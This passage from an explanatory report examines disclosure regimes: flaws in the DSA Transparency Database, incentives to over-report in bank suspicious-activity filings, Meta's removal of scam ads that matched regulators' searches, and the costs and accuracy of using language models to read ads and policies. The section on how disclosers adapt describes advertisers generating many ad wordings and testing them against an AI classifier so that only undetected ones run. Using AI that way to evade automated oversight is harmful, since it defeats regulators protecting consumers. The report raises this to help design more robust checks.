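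Finding a contradiction has not reliably led to action either. According to Tessa and colleagues, poor transparency was one reason the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. The €120 million fine two years later was for other breaches. By late 2025, X was still leaving decisions it made under its own terms out of the database.

*Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the database against its three aims under the DSA and concluded that it falls short. Those aims are transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions, and monitoring the spread of illegal content. The database probably comes closest to transparency, since it has made public an enormous amount of information that platforms used to keep private. It does less for scrutiny because nobody can judge a decision from a broad category and a reference to the platform's terms. Researchers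 have tried using language models to link statements to the specific rules behind them, but even the exact rule would not show whether the post broke it.

A database that records only removals and other restrictions cannot achieve the third aim. Suppose one platform hosts a million illegal posts and removes 10% of them, while another hosts 110,000 and removes 90%. They would look almost identical in the database, with 100,000 and 99,000 statements. The true number of illegal posts is the number of removals divided by the share the platform catches, and the database does not contain that share. Most platforms also classify illegal posts as breaches of their terms. Of the eight platforms Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Snapchat regularly used the optional field that marks such a post as illegal too.

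Some of these faults would be easy to fix. Trujillo and colleagues want more mandatory fields, clearer definitions of automation, and software checks on transparency reports before publication. The system could also reject a decision dated before the post it concerns. Platforms and national regulators discussed both the database and the reports at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

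Even with better forms, a platform could describe a fair removal and an unfair one in the same words. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, therefore also propose comparing the database and the reports with the platforms' internal data. For the runway video, a reviewer would use the reference number to find the original post, watch it, and check whether the stated rule, dates and use of automation were correct. Nobody could do this for 21 million statements a day, but a few thousand would be enough to estimate how often a platform's entries are wrong.

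## Why companies over-report, and how they shape what inspectors find

Audits of ad libraries and the DSA Transparency Database mostly found that companies disclosed too little. But a disclosure law can also lead a company to report too much, because regulators punish companies for failing to report but seldom for reporting unnecessarily. And if a company knows how an inspector will check it, it can clean up only what the check covers.

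### When silence costs more than a report

Let *p* be the chance that the law requires a company to report an item, *F* the fine for silence, and *c* the cost of making the report. A company that cares only about money will report the item if

*pF* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*F*.

Suppose the fine for failing to report is €10,000 and each report takes €50 of an employee's time. The company then reports anything with more than a one in 200 chance of being reportable. If software cuts the cost of a report to €0.10, that threshold falls to one in 100,000, and the company reports nearly everything.

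To see what this does to the reports, imagine a platform with a million ads.

| Ads | Number | Chance that each is reportable | Expected reportable ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Slightly odd | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 |

At €50 a report, the platform reports the suspicious and slightly odd ads. Of those 10,000 reports, 680 are justified, so a regulator who opens 500 at random will find about 34 real cases. At €0.10, the platform reports all million ads. These reports include the last 99 real cases, but a regulator who opens 500 at random will probably find no real cases at all.

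The rule assumes that the regulator always catches a company that stays silent. If it catches one in five, the expected fine is €2,000 and both thresholds are five times as high. If each report costs €50, the platform would then report only the 1,000 suspicious ads. At €0.10 per report, it would still report all one million ads, so even weak enforcement is enough to cause over-reporting when reports cost almost nothing.

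### The model of crying wolf

Banks faced this problem long before online platforms did, because they must tell the government when they suspect a customer of money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of how they respond. Its title refers to the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him.

In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets a hint about whether it is legitimate, but is never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey how strong its suspicion is. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes a case the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer. Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time.

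Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are money laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time. It will flag 900 of the laundering cases and 9,900 legitimate transfers. Investigators who have time to examine 6,000 transfers will find about 500 laundering cases if they choose at random from those 10,800 reports. If a very high fine leads the bank to report all 100,000 transfers, the same investigators will find only about 60, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

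Higher fines therefore help only up to a point. With a low fine, the bank saves money by not monitoring. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports what looks suspicious. With a very high fine, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to their original level. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank is paying to monitor transactions and file useless reports.

A moderate fine that works may not exist. It has to be high enough to make the bank look and low enough that the bank does not report everything. Let *m* be the cost of monitoring a transaction, *α* the share of transactions that are laundering, and *δ* the accuracy of the bank's checks. Takáts shows that a suitable fine exists only if

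*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − *α*)(2*δ* − 1) / (1 − *δ*).

In the example, the multiplier on *c* is 7.92. If a report costs €50, a suitable fine exists as long as monitoring costs no more than €396 per transaction. If a report costs €0.10, the limit is €0.79. The effect of AI therefore depends on which cost it reduces. Software that only writes reports makes crying wolf more likely, but software that cuts reporting and monitoring costs by the same proportion leaves the condition unchanged. More accurate monitoring raises the limit, since at 99% accuracy the multiplier is 97.

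Takáts proposes three remedies. The government could lower its fines, or promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines. It could also charge a fee for each report, to discourage banks from reporting weak suspicions, and return the money to the industry as a whole. Counterintuitively, the model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. Investigators already look harder for those crimes, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be fined, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report.

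### What happened to the bank reports

Takáts's own evidence comes from the United States. Fines by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that collects banks' suspicious activity reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual growth in the number of reports more than doubled after 2000, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were reporting conduct whether or not it was suspicious. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after September 11, 2001.

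Evidence from Italy is less favorable to the theory. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model allows for this, because pressure improves reporting until the pressure becomes excessive. But a rising number of reports is therefore not enough to show that banks are over-reporting.

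American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). German filings grew much faster, rising 41% in 2025 to 374,693, according to Boffa's *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* (2026). The German agency that receives them sent far fewer analyses to law enforcement that year. This looks like a result of over-reporting, though the agency had also become more selective about what it analyzed.

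FinCEN does not say what share of suspicious activity reports investigators use. Its best figures cover criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Of those opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a financial institution or other business, but 88.6% involved a main suspect who appeared in at least one report.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the lower figure to argue that the system doesn't work. The comparison in the title is somewhat unfair because the 275 is an estimate of investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, while the 28.7 million covers reports of every kind, most of them automatic notices of large cash payments. Dividing the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports by 275 gives about one investigation per 17,000 reports. This is still a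 very low rate, but it counts only one agency and leaves out reports that helped with cases already open.

The automatic cash reports show that an outdated rule can cause over-reporting even when companies feel no fear or uncertainty. American institutions must file one whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The government set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. If it had, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014.

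Anthony objects that most reports help only after investigators have a suspect. This is a serious argument against collecting the data without a warrant, but it also explains why the reports keep some value despite their number. Alerts are useful only if most of them are worth attention, whereas an archive can hold millions of irrelevant entries and still help someone who searches for a name. Government users searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in 2025. Some officials do still use the reports as alerts. The IRS takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts that look through them for new leads.

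In April 2026, FinCEN proposed something close to Takáts's first remedy. Regulators would focus on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule AML CFT Programs* (2026). But Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director described a similar policy in 2014. Filings have still grown in recent years, so writing the policy into a rule may not change much. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

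### Would companies label everything as AI-made?

Over-reporting would damage AI labels more than ad libraries, because a label is an alert. Takáts makes a similar point about product warnings. An injured customer may sue a manufacturer that omits a warning, but nobody sues over an unnecessary one. Manufacturers therefore add more warnings, and customers stop reading them.

Whether companies over-label AI content depends on how much a label costs them compared with the fine they expect. The ad in the earlier example would lose about $2,800 in clicks, more than New York's penalty for a first violation, so over-labeling is unlikely under that law. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million. If an advertiser expected a 1% chance of paying that much for an unlabeled deepfake, the expected fine would be €150,000. An advertiser who would lose €2,800 in clicks by labeling would then label any ad with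 more than about a 2% chance of counting as a deepfake. A typical fine would probably be far smaller, which would raise that threshold.

Blanket labels are more likely on ordinary posts and AI-written text, where the company may lose almost nothing by adding them. The legal definitions are also unclear in places. A publisher may not know whether a chatbot's changes to an article count as standard editing, and can easily avoid the question by adding a label.

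Lost clicks discourage unnecessary labels, somewhat as Takáts's reporting fee discourages unnecessary reports, but they discourage necessary labels just as much. Regulators could do better by penalizing only false labels. This is impractical for bank reports, since nobody can reconstruct the bank's suspicion, but a photographer can often prove with the original file that a picture is real. People whose work is wrongly labeled can also complain, as photographers did when Meta put "Made with AI" on their retouched pictures. Meta introduced that label two years before the EU's labeling fines applied, so it wasn't crying wolf to avoid them.

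Labels could also be graded rather than yes-or-no. China distinguishes between confirmed, possible and suspected AI content, which relaxes the model's assumption that a report cannot show how strong the evidence is. If a platform labeled everything but graded its labels honestly, viewers could ignore the weakest grade.

### Hiding something among true documents

Companies that over-report to avoid a fine may not want to hide anything, but others over-report for that purpose. When they have to disclose something embarrassing, they release so much other material that readers spend their time on that instead. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) describe this tactic in *Managing Opacity* and call it strategic opacity. Bratich (2016), in *Occult(ing) Transparency*, uses the term "data dumps".

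Suppose a regulator asks a platform for its records on scam ads, and one memo shows that managers knew about a problem and ignored it. The platform sends 200,000 pages, including the memo. A lawyer who reads 500 pages a day will need 400 working days to read them all. Every page is genuine, so the regulator cannot accuse the platform of lying or withholding evidence, and the platform can say it cooperated fully.

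Stohl and colleagues distinguish visibility from transparency. Information is visible if someone has recorded and stored it, the owner has approved its release, and outsiders can access it. It is transparent only if outsiders can use it to understand what an organization did and why. Stohl and colleagues propose that beyond some point, more visibility reduces transparency, contrary to the usual assumption. They call this the transparency paradox.

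Their article is theoretical and does not measure where that point lies. The paradox also depends partly on their definitions. They count information as less accessible the more effort it takes to obtain, and finding a memo among 200,000 pages takes a lot of effort. One could equally say the platform made the memo less visible. Either way, a law that requires only publication does little to stop the tactic, because the company has published everything.

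The order of the material can matter as much as the amount. Stohl and colleagues recall that in the early 1970s, the London School of Economics library listed some of its books only in the order they had arrived. Even a complete list of this kind would be nearly useless to someone looking for books on a particular subject.

Outsiders will often struggle to tell strategic opacity from carelessness. A competent programmer could recover anything hidden by the duplicate entries in X's oversized file, but the file was an obstacle for readers without those skills, whether or not X intended it to be. Regulators can avoid having to prove intent by requiring specific results, such as a working search function and no duplicate entries.

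### The searches that Japanese regulators ran

In December 2025, Reuters used internal Meta documents to describe how the company had made scam ads harder for regulators to find. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, republished the investigation.

In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-made videos or pictures of celebrities appearing to endorse products. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. The company estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

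Meta's staff knew that the regulators were searching its ad library as a "simple test" of how well it handled scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most often to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

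Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none on the last four days of the effort. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, though the documents cannot show whether it would have if the searches had still turned up scams.

Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Its staff built keyword lists for each country based on what regulators might search for. Managers considered removing keyword search from the library, but decided against it because they feared how regulators would react.

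They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid ads that Meta had already blocked unless the user asked for them. Meta's systems also rechecked the ads that came up in new searches and removed violations they had missed. This protects users from those ads, but it makes scams harder to count. If a researcher searches for "guaranteed profit" on Monday, Meta may remove some of the results, and a count on Tuesday will then understate how many scams remain among ads that nobody has searched for.

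Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because Meta removed them from its platforms too. He added that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that deleting scam ads helps the people who would have seen them, but deleting the ones regulators would find makes their searches a poor measure of how many remain. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' keywords find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the regulators' count falls to zero, while the true number falls by only 10%. A drop in the count would have been reasonable evidence of a similar drop across the platform before Meta knew the keywords,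 but afterwards it showed mainly that Meta had found the same ads as the regulators.

In a separate investigation of Meta's documents, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz found an internal estimate from December 2024 that the company showed users "higher risk" scam ads 15 billion times a day. Finding no scams in the results of a few searches for four days is very weak evidence about a total that large.

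The decline in user reports is better evidence for Meta, because it does not depend on the regulators' keywords. But Meta counts those reports itself, and people do not report scams that fool them.

A test that a company can predict can still be useful. If the regulators' keywords had found 9,000 of the 10,000 scam ads, Meta could have passed only by removing nearly all of them. Los Angeles restaurants knew what inspectors would look for, and a kitchen cleaned to pass inspection is at least clean that day. But a keyword test covers only ads that match the keywords, and scammers can use generative AI to reword their ads almost for free. Regulators would learn more from ads chosen at random, because Meta could not know in advance which ones to delete.

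## Using AI to read disclosures

Overload and accumulation are limits of human readers. A borrower cannot read a hundred pages of mortgage forms at the signing table, but a language model can process them in one request, and software can send thousands of requests at once. The technology that multiplies ads therefore also reduces the time and money needed to read them. If these savings outpace the growth of content, volume might stop being a problem for the reading step of the disclosure chain. The savings are real, but it is much less certain that the models read accurately.

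### What it costs to read a million ads

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Suppose an ad with a short text and one picture takes 1,000 tokens, the instructions explaining the rule take another 500, and the model gives a verdict and a reason in 100. A million ads then need 1.5 billion tokens of input and 100 million of output. The table uses autumn 2026 list prices from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The last column assumes the model also spends 1,000 tokens per ad reasoning before it answers, and these count as output.

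| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of a million ads, short answer | Cost with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 | $700 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20,000 | $70,000 |

At two and a half minutes per ad, people would need about 41,700 hours, which would cost $1.25 million at $30 an hour. Even the most expensive option in the table costs far less.

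Reading ads with AI is also fast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists the usage limits for an earlier cheap model. At the highest tier, which allows 30,000 requests a minute, a customer could process a million ads in 33 minutes. At the lowest tier it would take a little over two days. Downloading the ads one at a time from Meta's library would take about 2,800 hours at ten seconds each.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the $200 cost of reading one million ads fell 13-fold a year for two years, reading 100 million would cost about $120.

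That is probably too optimistic for a task that cheap models can already do. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year. The Epoch AI benchmarks also cover mathematics, science and games, not reading ads. But OpenAI's prices support the general trend. In July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Its successor, released in September, cost half that or less, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

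At these prices, a regulator could afford to have a model read even the DSA Transparency Database. If each statement takes 600 tokens, including instructions, and each answer takes 50, GPT-6 Luna could process all 21 million daily statements for about $1,800 a day, although many of those statements would be vague.

### How accurate machine readers are

Some useful tasks need no language model. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used a program that matched text in images, such as the word "Shop", prices and percentages, to find the ads among 80,169 items that people had viewed on TikTok. One researcher checked a random sample of 500 items and found that the program had sorted all of them correctly, 142 as ads and 358 as other items.

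Finding ads that lack a label takes more judgment. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used a small image-and-text model to examine three frames from each TikTok video. The model looked for platform labels and, in unlabeled videos, for signs of advertising such as discount codes and product endorsements. In a manual check of 113 videos, it had identified the type of ad correctly about nine times in ten. Finding content that should have carried a disclosure but didn't could be one of the better uses of machine reading.

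The same approach could help detect undeclared political ads. Facebook's software caught only 22% of those in 2020 and 2021. *Beyond the Link* (2025) tested newer language models on news articles and found that some missed little political content but wrongly flagged more nonpolitical content. Ads may be harder to classify than articles, since an ad calling for peace and quiet can be political without mentioning a vote.

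Scams are even harder to detect. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani et al., 2026) tested nine models on 2,742 texts, mostly messages that people had posted or submitted as screenshots. Human annotators had labeled each text as a scam, clean or uncertain. The best model matched 65% of the labels, while a program that called everything a scam would have matched 47%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

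However, better models that see only the text will not solve every part of that test. The annotators labeled 802 of the texts, or 29%, as uncertain because even experts could not decide without outside facts, such as the sender's email address or where a link led.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between types of scam. The system in *Scam Shield* (2025), which takes a vote among several models, caught over 97% of finance, loan and pet scams, but only 77% of lottery scams and 73% of romance scams, which rely more on emotion than on talk of money.

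Language models compare best with human readers on long documents. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers answered four questions about online shops' privacy policies and compared their answers with a language model's. The answers matched more than 80% of the time on three of the questions. Some of the disagreements arose because the researchers had mistakenly overlooked statements in policies that were unusually long (one had 5,930 words, three times the average) or split across as many as 26 fold-out menus.

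The results are much worse for matching platforms' rules to the categories in the DSA Transparency Database. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to identify which of the database's 17 categories each passage concerned in 447 policy documents from 31 large online services. One of the researchers then categorized 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. Measured against those choices, the model's precision was 30% and its recall 43%.

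Those figures cannot show whether the model or the annotator was right, because the annotator had no legal training and nobody repeated the work. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that the categories may be partly to blame. For example, the catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms has keywords for nudity and age limits, which overlap with the category for protecting minors. If two categories fit a rule equally well, even a more capable model can't find the correct one. The model also chose the catch-all more often than any other category, although it had no legal risk to avoid, so platforms' heavy use of it may come partly from the form.

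Ranucci and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Eßer and Spanakis linked TikTok's statements of reasons to clauses in its terms. After annotating 100 statements, Eßer and Spanakis concluded that both the statements and the clauses were often very broad. Software can find the closest clause, but a reader learns little from the match if the clause is that broad.

### Finding 5,000 bad ads in a million

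Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the items it looks for are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a million ads (0.5%) break a rule. A classifier with 95% recall flags 4,750 of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other 995,000 ads, that adds 19,900 false alarms. Only 19% of the 24,650 ads it flags break the rule.

Let *b* be the share of ads that break the rule, *r* the classifier's recall, and *f* the share of lawful ads that it wrongly flags. Its precision is then

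*br* / (*br* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

| Share of ads that break the rule | Precision at 95% recall and 2% false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.05% | 2% |

Laboratory tests can make a classifier look far more useful than it would be in an ad library, where violations are rarer. Scams made up 47% of the texts that Topcuoglu and colleagues used. In a test like that, a classifier could be right about 98% of the items it flagged, but the same classifier could be wrong about four in five of its flags when violations are rare.

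Small tests also can't measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. The program in *From Scroll to Sale* made no mistakes on 358 items that weren't ads. But a program that wrongly flags 0.8% of items would still have about a one in 18 chance of making no mistakes on the same test, and it would raise 8,000 false alarms across a million lawful ads.

The obvious remedy is to check the flagged ads again. A cheap model can screen all million ads for $200, and GPT-6 Astra can then examine the 24,650 flagged, with reasoning, for about $1,700. Suppose the second check also has 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. The table gives the reading time for the team of five, which reads 20,000 ads a month.

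| Method | Ads left for people | Ads among them that break the rule | Precision | Team's reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No classifier | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 50 months |
| One classifier | 24,650 | 4,750 | 19% | 5 weeks |
| Second check, independent mistakes | 4,911 | 4,513 | 92% | 1 week |
| Second check repeats half the false alarms | 14,463 | 4,513 | 31% | 3 weeks |

The two models' errors are unlikely to be independent if both models see only the ad. If both mistake a joke about 2,000 night flights for a factual claim, the second check confirms the error. A second check should work better if it uses different information, for example by comparing the number of flights with the airport's published plans or looking up the sponsor in a company register. Adding a second check also increases the number of missed cases, because overall recall falls from 95% to 90%.

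Those reading times cover only a first look. If documenting each of the 4,513 real violations took two hours, the team would need almost 11 months. *From UI to Code* (2026) describes a tool for finding mobile apps that break advertising rules, which reported 383 violations in 2,047 apps. The researchers confirmed every case they checked by hand, but because of the effort involved, they checked only ten for each category of rule. A tool that is right 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right in a category.

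In the best case in the table, people read only about one ad in 200, but the number they have to read still grows with the total number of ads. A hundredfold increase in ads would leave the team 491,000 to read, and each month's ads would take them about two years. Grouping near-duplicates could reduce that work. A lower false-alarm rate could too, but only up to a point, because most of the 491,000 would be real violations.

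### How disclosers adapt

Companies change what they write when they know software will read it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang found that American companies whose financial filings attracted more automated downloads made those filings easier for software to process. Many investors' programs measured a filing's tone by counting negative words, and in 2011 two finance researchers, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a widely used list of such words. Companies with many machine readers then began to avoid the words on the list, which could improve a filing's score even if the company's results hadn't improved.

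Some of this adaptation helps readers, since a filing that software can process easily is more useful to everyone. Machine reading could also restore some of the deterrence lost to the volume of disclosures, because dishonest sponsors have good reason to fear a program that reads every entry.

Language models are harder to evade than word counts because they can recognize the same claim in different words. But advertisers can use these models too. If the rival airport wants to run a false claim, its agency can generate 2,000 wordings and test them on GPT-6 Luna for 40 cents. With 95% recall, the model would miss about 100, and the agency could publish only those. A regulator using the same model and instructions would catch none of them. A classifier's recall on ordinary ads can therefore be a poor guide to its recall on ads written to evade it.

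*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) simulated advertisers who changed the style of ads blended into chatbot answers to avoid detection. Simple detectors, light enough to run on a phone, often failed when the style changed, while more complex models trained to locate the exact words of the ad largely kept working. A regulator therefore needs to test a classifier against this kind of evasion before relying on it.

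Meta's response to the Japanese searches suggests that a regulator should also keep its instructions secret and change them often. Secrecy makes it harder for an advertiser to challenge a flag, but this matters less if a person checks each flagged ad before anyone acts, because the ad itself is then the evidence. Another reason for the human check is that people can write text specifically to mislead a machine reader.

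### What machine reading cannot supply

No reader can recover facts that a platform did not record or release. For *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026), researchers collected over 110,000 political ads that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. They also downloaded about 170,000 images and videos from the ads, but could not get data on whether advertisers had targeted people by interests, behavior or job title. *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) reports similar gaps and notes that Meta publishes only ranges for an ad's spending and reach.

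A language model could guess some of the missing facts. It might infer from an ad about noise at a primary school that the sponsor was targeting parents. The guess could be a useful lead, but it isn't evidence of what the sponsor chose. Published audience figures can also mislead about targeting. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), which used language models to sort 8,047 American election ads by topic, warns that the ad library's age and gender figures describe who saw an ad, not necessarily whom the advertiser wanted to reach.

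Faults in how disclosures are recorded and stored limit every later reader. Better AI cannot identify a payer listed only as "ddd", or judge a removed post from a statement that does not include it. It also does not make AI labels easier to count when platforms leave them out of their data exports.

Machine reading does not oblige anyone to act on what it finds, either. *From UI to Code* states that the violations it found were reported to Google Play and Meta, and that Meta's review was still under way when the paper was submitted. A regulator that can bring only a few cases a year gains little from a list of 4,513 violations unless it can pick out the worst or deal with many at once. It could issue penalties automatically, but even in the best case in the earlier table, 398 lawful advertisers would receive one.

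### An AI reader for everyone

Researchers and regulators work on whole archives of disclosures, but disclosures also pile up for ordinary people, who could have software read them. McDonald and Cranor estimated that a person would need 244 hours to read the 1,462 privacy policies they encounter in a year. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a model could read all of them and write a 150-word summary of each for about 70 cents.

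Someone would still have to read the summaries, which would take about 15 hours a year. With a hundred times as many policies, it would take almost 1,500 hours. Shortening disclosures, even by machine, slows accumulation but doesn't end it. To end it, the software must leave out most disclosures and mention only those that matter to its user.

The software would then have the rare-item problem. Suppose someone sees 40 ads a day, 0.5% of which break a rule, and the software has the same 95% recall and 2% false-alarm rate. It would give about one warning a day, and four in five would be wrong. Most people would probably soon ignore the warnings, as they ignore others. The software's maker could show only the strongest warnings, but would have to decide how many real violations to let through.

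So a personal reader mostly moves the user's trust from the advertiser to the company that makes the reader. That company decides which facts count as important, and users will rarely notice what the software leaves out. The company may also have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, sells ads and makes AI models, so offering a strict reader could reduce its advertising revenue.

Besides warning people, the software could refuse to buy from a shop whose contract terms its user dislikes. Sellers might then finally face the informed minority of buyers that economists hoped for. The few shoppers who opened license agreements in Marotta-Wurgler's study were as likely to buy when the terms were harsh as when they were mild, whereas software would apply its settings every time. But most people would probably keep the default settings, so a few AI companies would decide which terms millions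 of buyers refuse.

Using AI to read disclosures could still be better than leaving them unread. Outsiders can test an AI reader by giving it thousands of contracts and ads with known faults, and users can switch to another if it does badly. Such tests are much easier to run on a few widely used products than on millions of separate advertisers. They would be most convincing if the testers were independent of the maker and kept their test items secret, so that the maker could not tune the software to pass.

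## Sampling and researchers' access to data

Even with accurate AI readers, people have more flagged ads to check as the total number of ads grows. But a regulator that only wants to know how common a violation is can read a random sample, which hardly has to grow as the number of ads does. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they question about a thousand people to estimate the opinions of a whole country.

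### How many items to read

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share *p* of a platform's ads name a false sponsor. The number of ads it must draw at random is

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *e* is the margin of error it will accept and *z* depends on how confident it wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). It doesn't know *p* in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of two percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,400 ads.

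The formula does not include the total number of ads, which matters only when the sample is a large share of them. With a correction for this, the regulator needs about 1,940 ads out of 10,000, 2,395 out of a million, and 2,401 out of a billion. At two and a half minutes per ad, the team of five could read any of these samples in two or three days.

A margin of two points is too wide for uncommon violations. If 0.5% of ads break a rule, a sample of 2,400 will contain about 12 of them, and the regulator can conclude only that the rate is roughly between 0.2% and 0.8%. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes a sample of about 19,000 ads, almost a full month's work for the team. This sample size, too, is about the same for 100 million ads as for a billion.

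The independent auditors who check the largest platforms each year often read only a small number of items. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) compares their first reports under the DSA. When there were more than 250 cases, the accounting firm EY typically checked 25, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. EY was right to use the same sample size for large and very large totals, but 25 is very few. A platform that handles 5% of its cases wrongly has a 28% chance of showing no errors in a sample that small. With 95% confidence, a clean result can't rule out an error rate of 11%.

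Some platforms already use larger samples for their own purposes. Snapchat draws posts at random every day to estimate what share of them break its rules, with a margin of error of five percentage points, which would take about 385 posts. YouTube has people review random samples to estimate how many violations its software missed, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not find the sample size in YouTube's report.

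### What a sample misses

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare items. If a share *p* of ads break a rule, the chance that *n* random ads include no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, *n* must be about 3/*p*.

| Share of ads that break the rule | Ads to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time for the team of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
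| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 months |

Suppose one ad in 100,000 shows a fake video of a real politician confessing to a crime. On a platform with a billion ads, that would be 10,000 ads, and a team that read a random sample of 300,000 would find about three. A language model could read the 300,000 for about $60, but its false alarms would probably far outnumber those three. Regulators still need complaints, searches and classifiers to catch individual offenders.

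Sampling can, however, show how well a classifier works on real ads. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 24,650 of a million ads. A regulator could use stratified sampling, reading 1,200 of the flagged ads and 1,200 of the unflagged ones. The flagged sample would show what share of the flags were right, to within about two percentage points. If no ad in the unflagged sample broke the rule, the classifier probably missed fewer than 2,500 violations.

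### Drawing a fair sample

The regulator must draw from a sampling frame, which is the full list of ads. Gaps in that list can do more damage than a small sample. Let *c* be the share of all ads that are on the list, *r* the rate of violations among those ads, and *m* the rate among the missing ones. The true rate is then

*cr* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

Suppose a very large sample puts *r* at 2%. If the list covers half of all ads, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. If it covers 95%, the range is 1.9% to 6.9%. Reading more ads from the list does not narrow either range.

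Missing ads are probably worse than average, because platforms remove ads that break their rules and dishonest advertisers delete their own. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month for the first 18 months, or roughly a third in total. A platform should therefore keep deleted items on the list, or the regulator should sample continuously.

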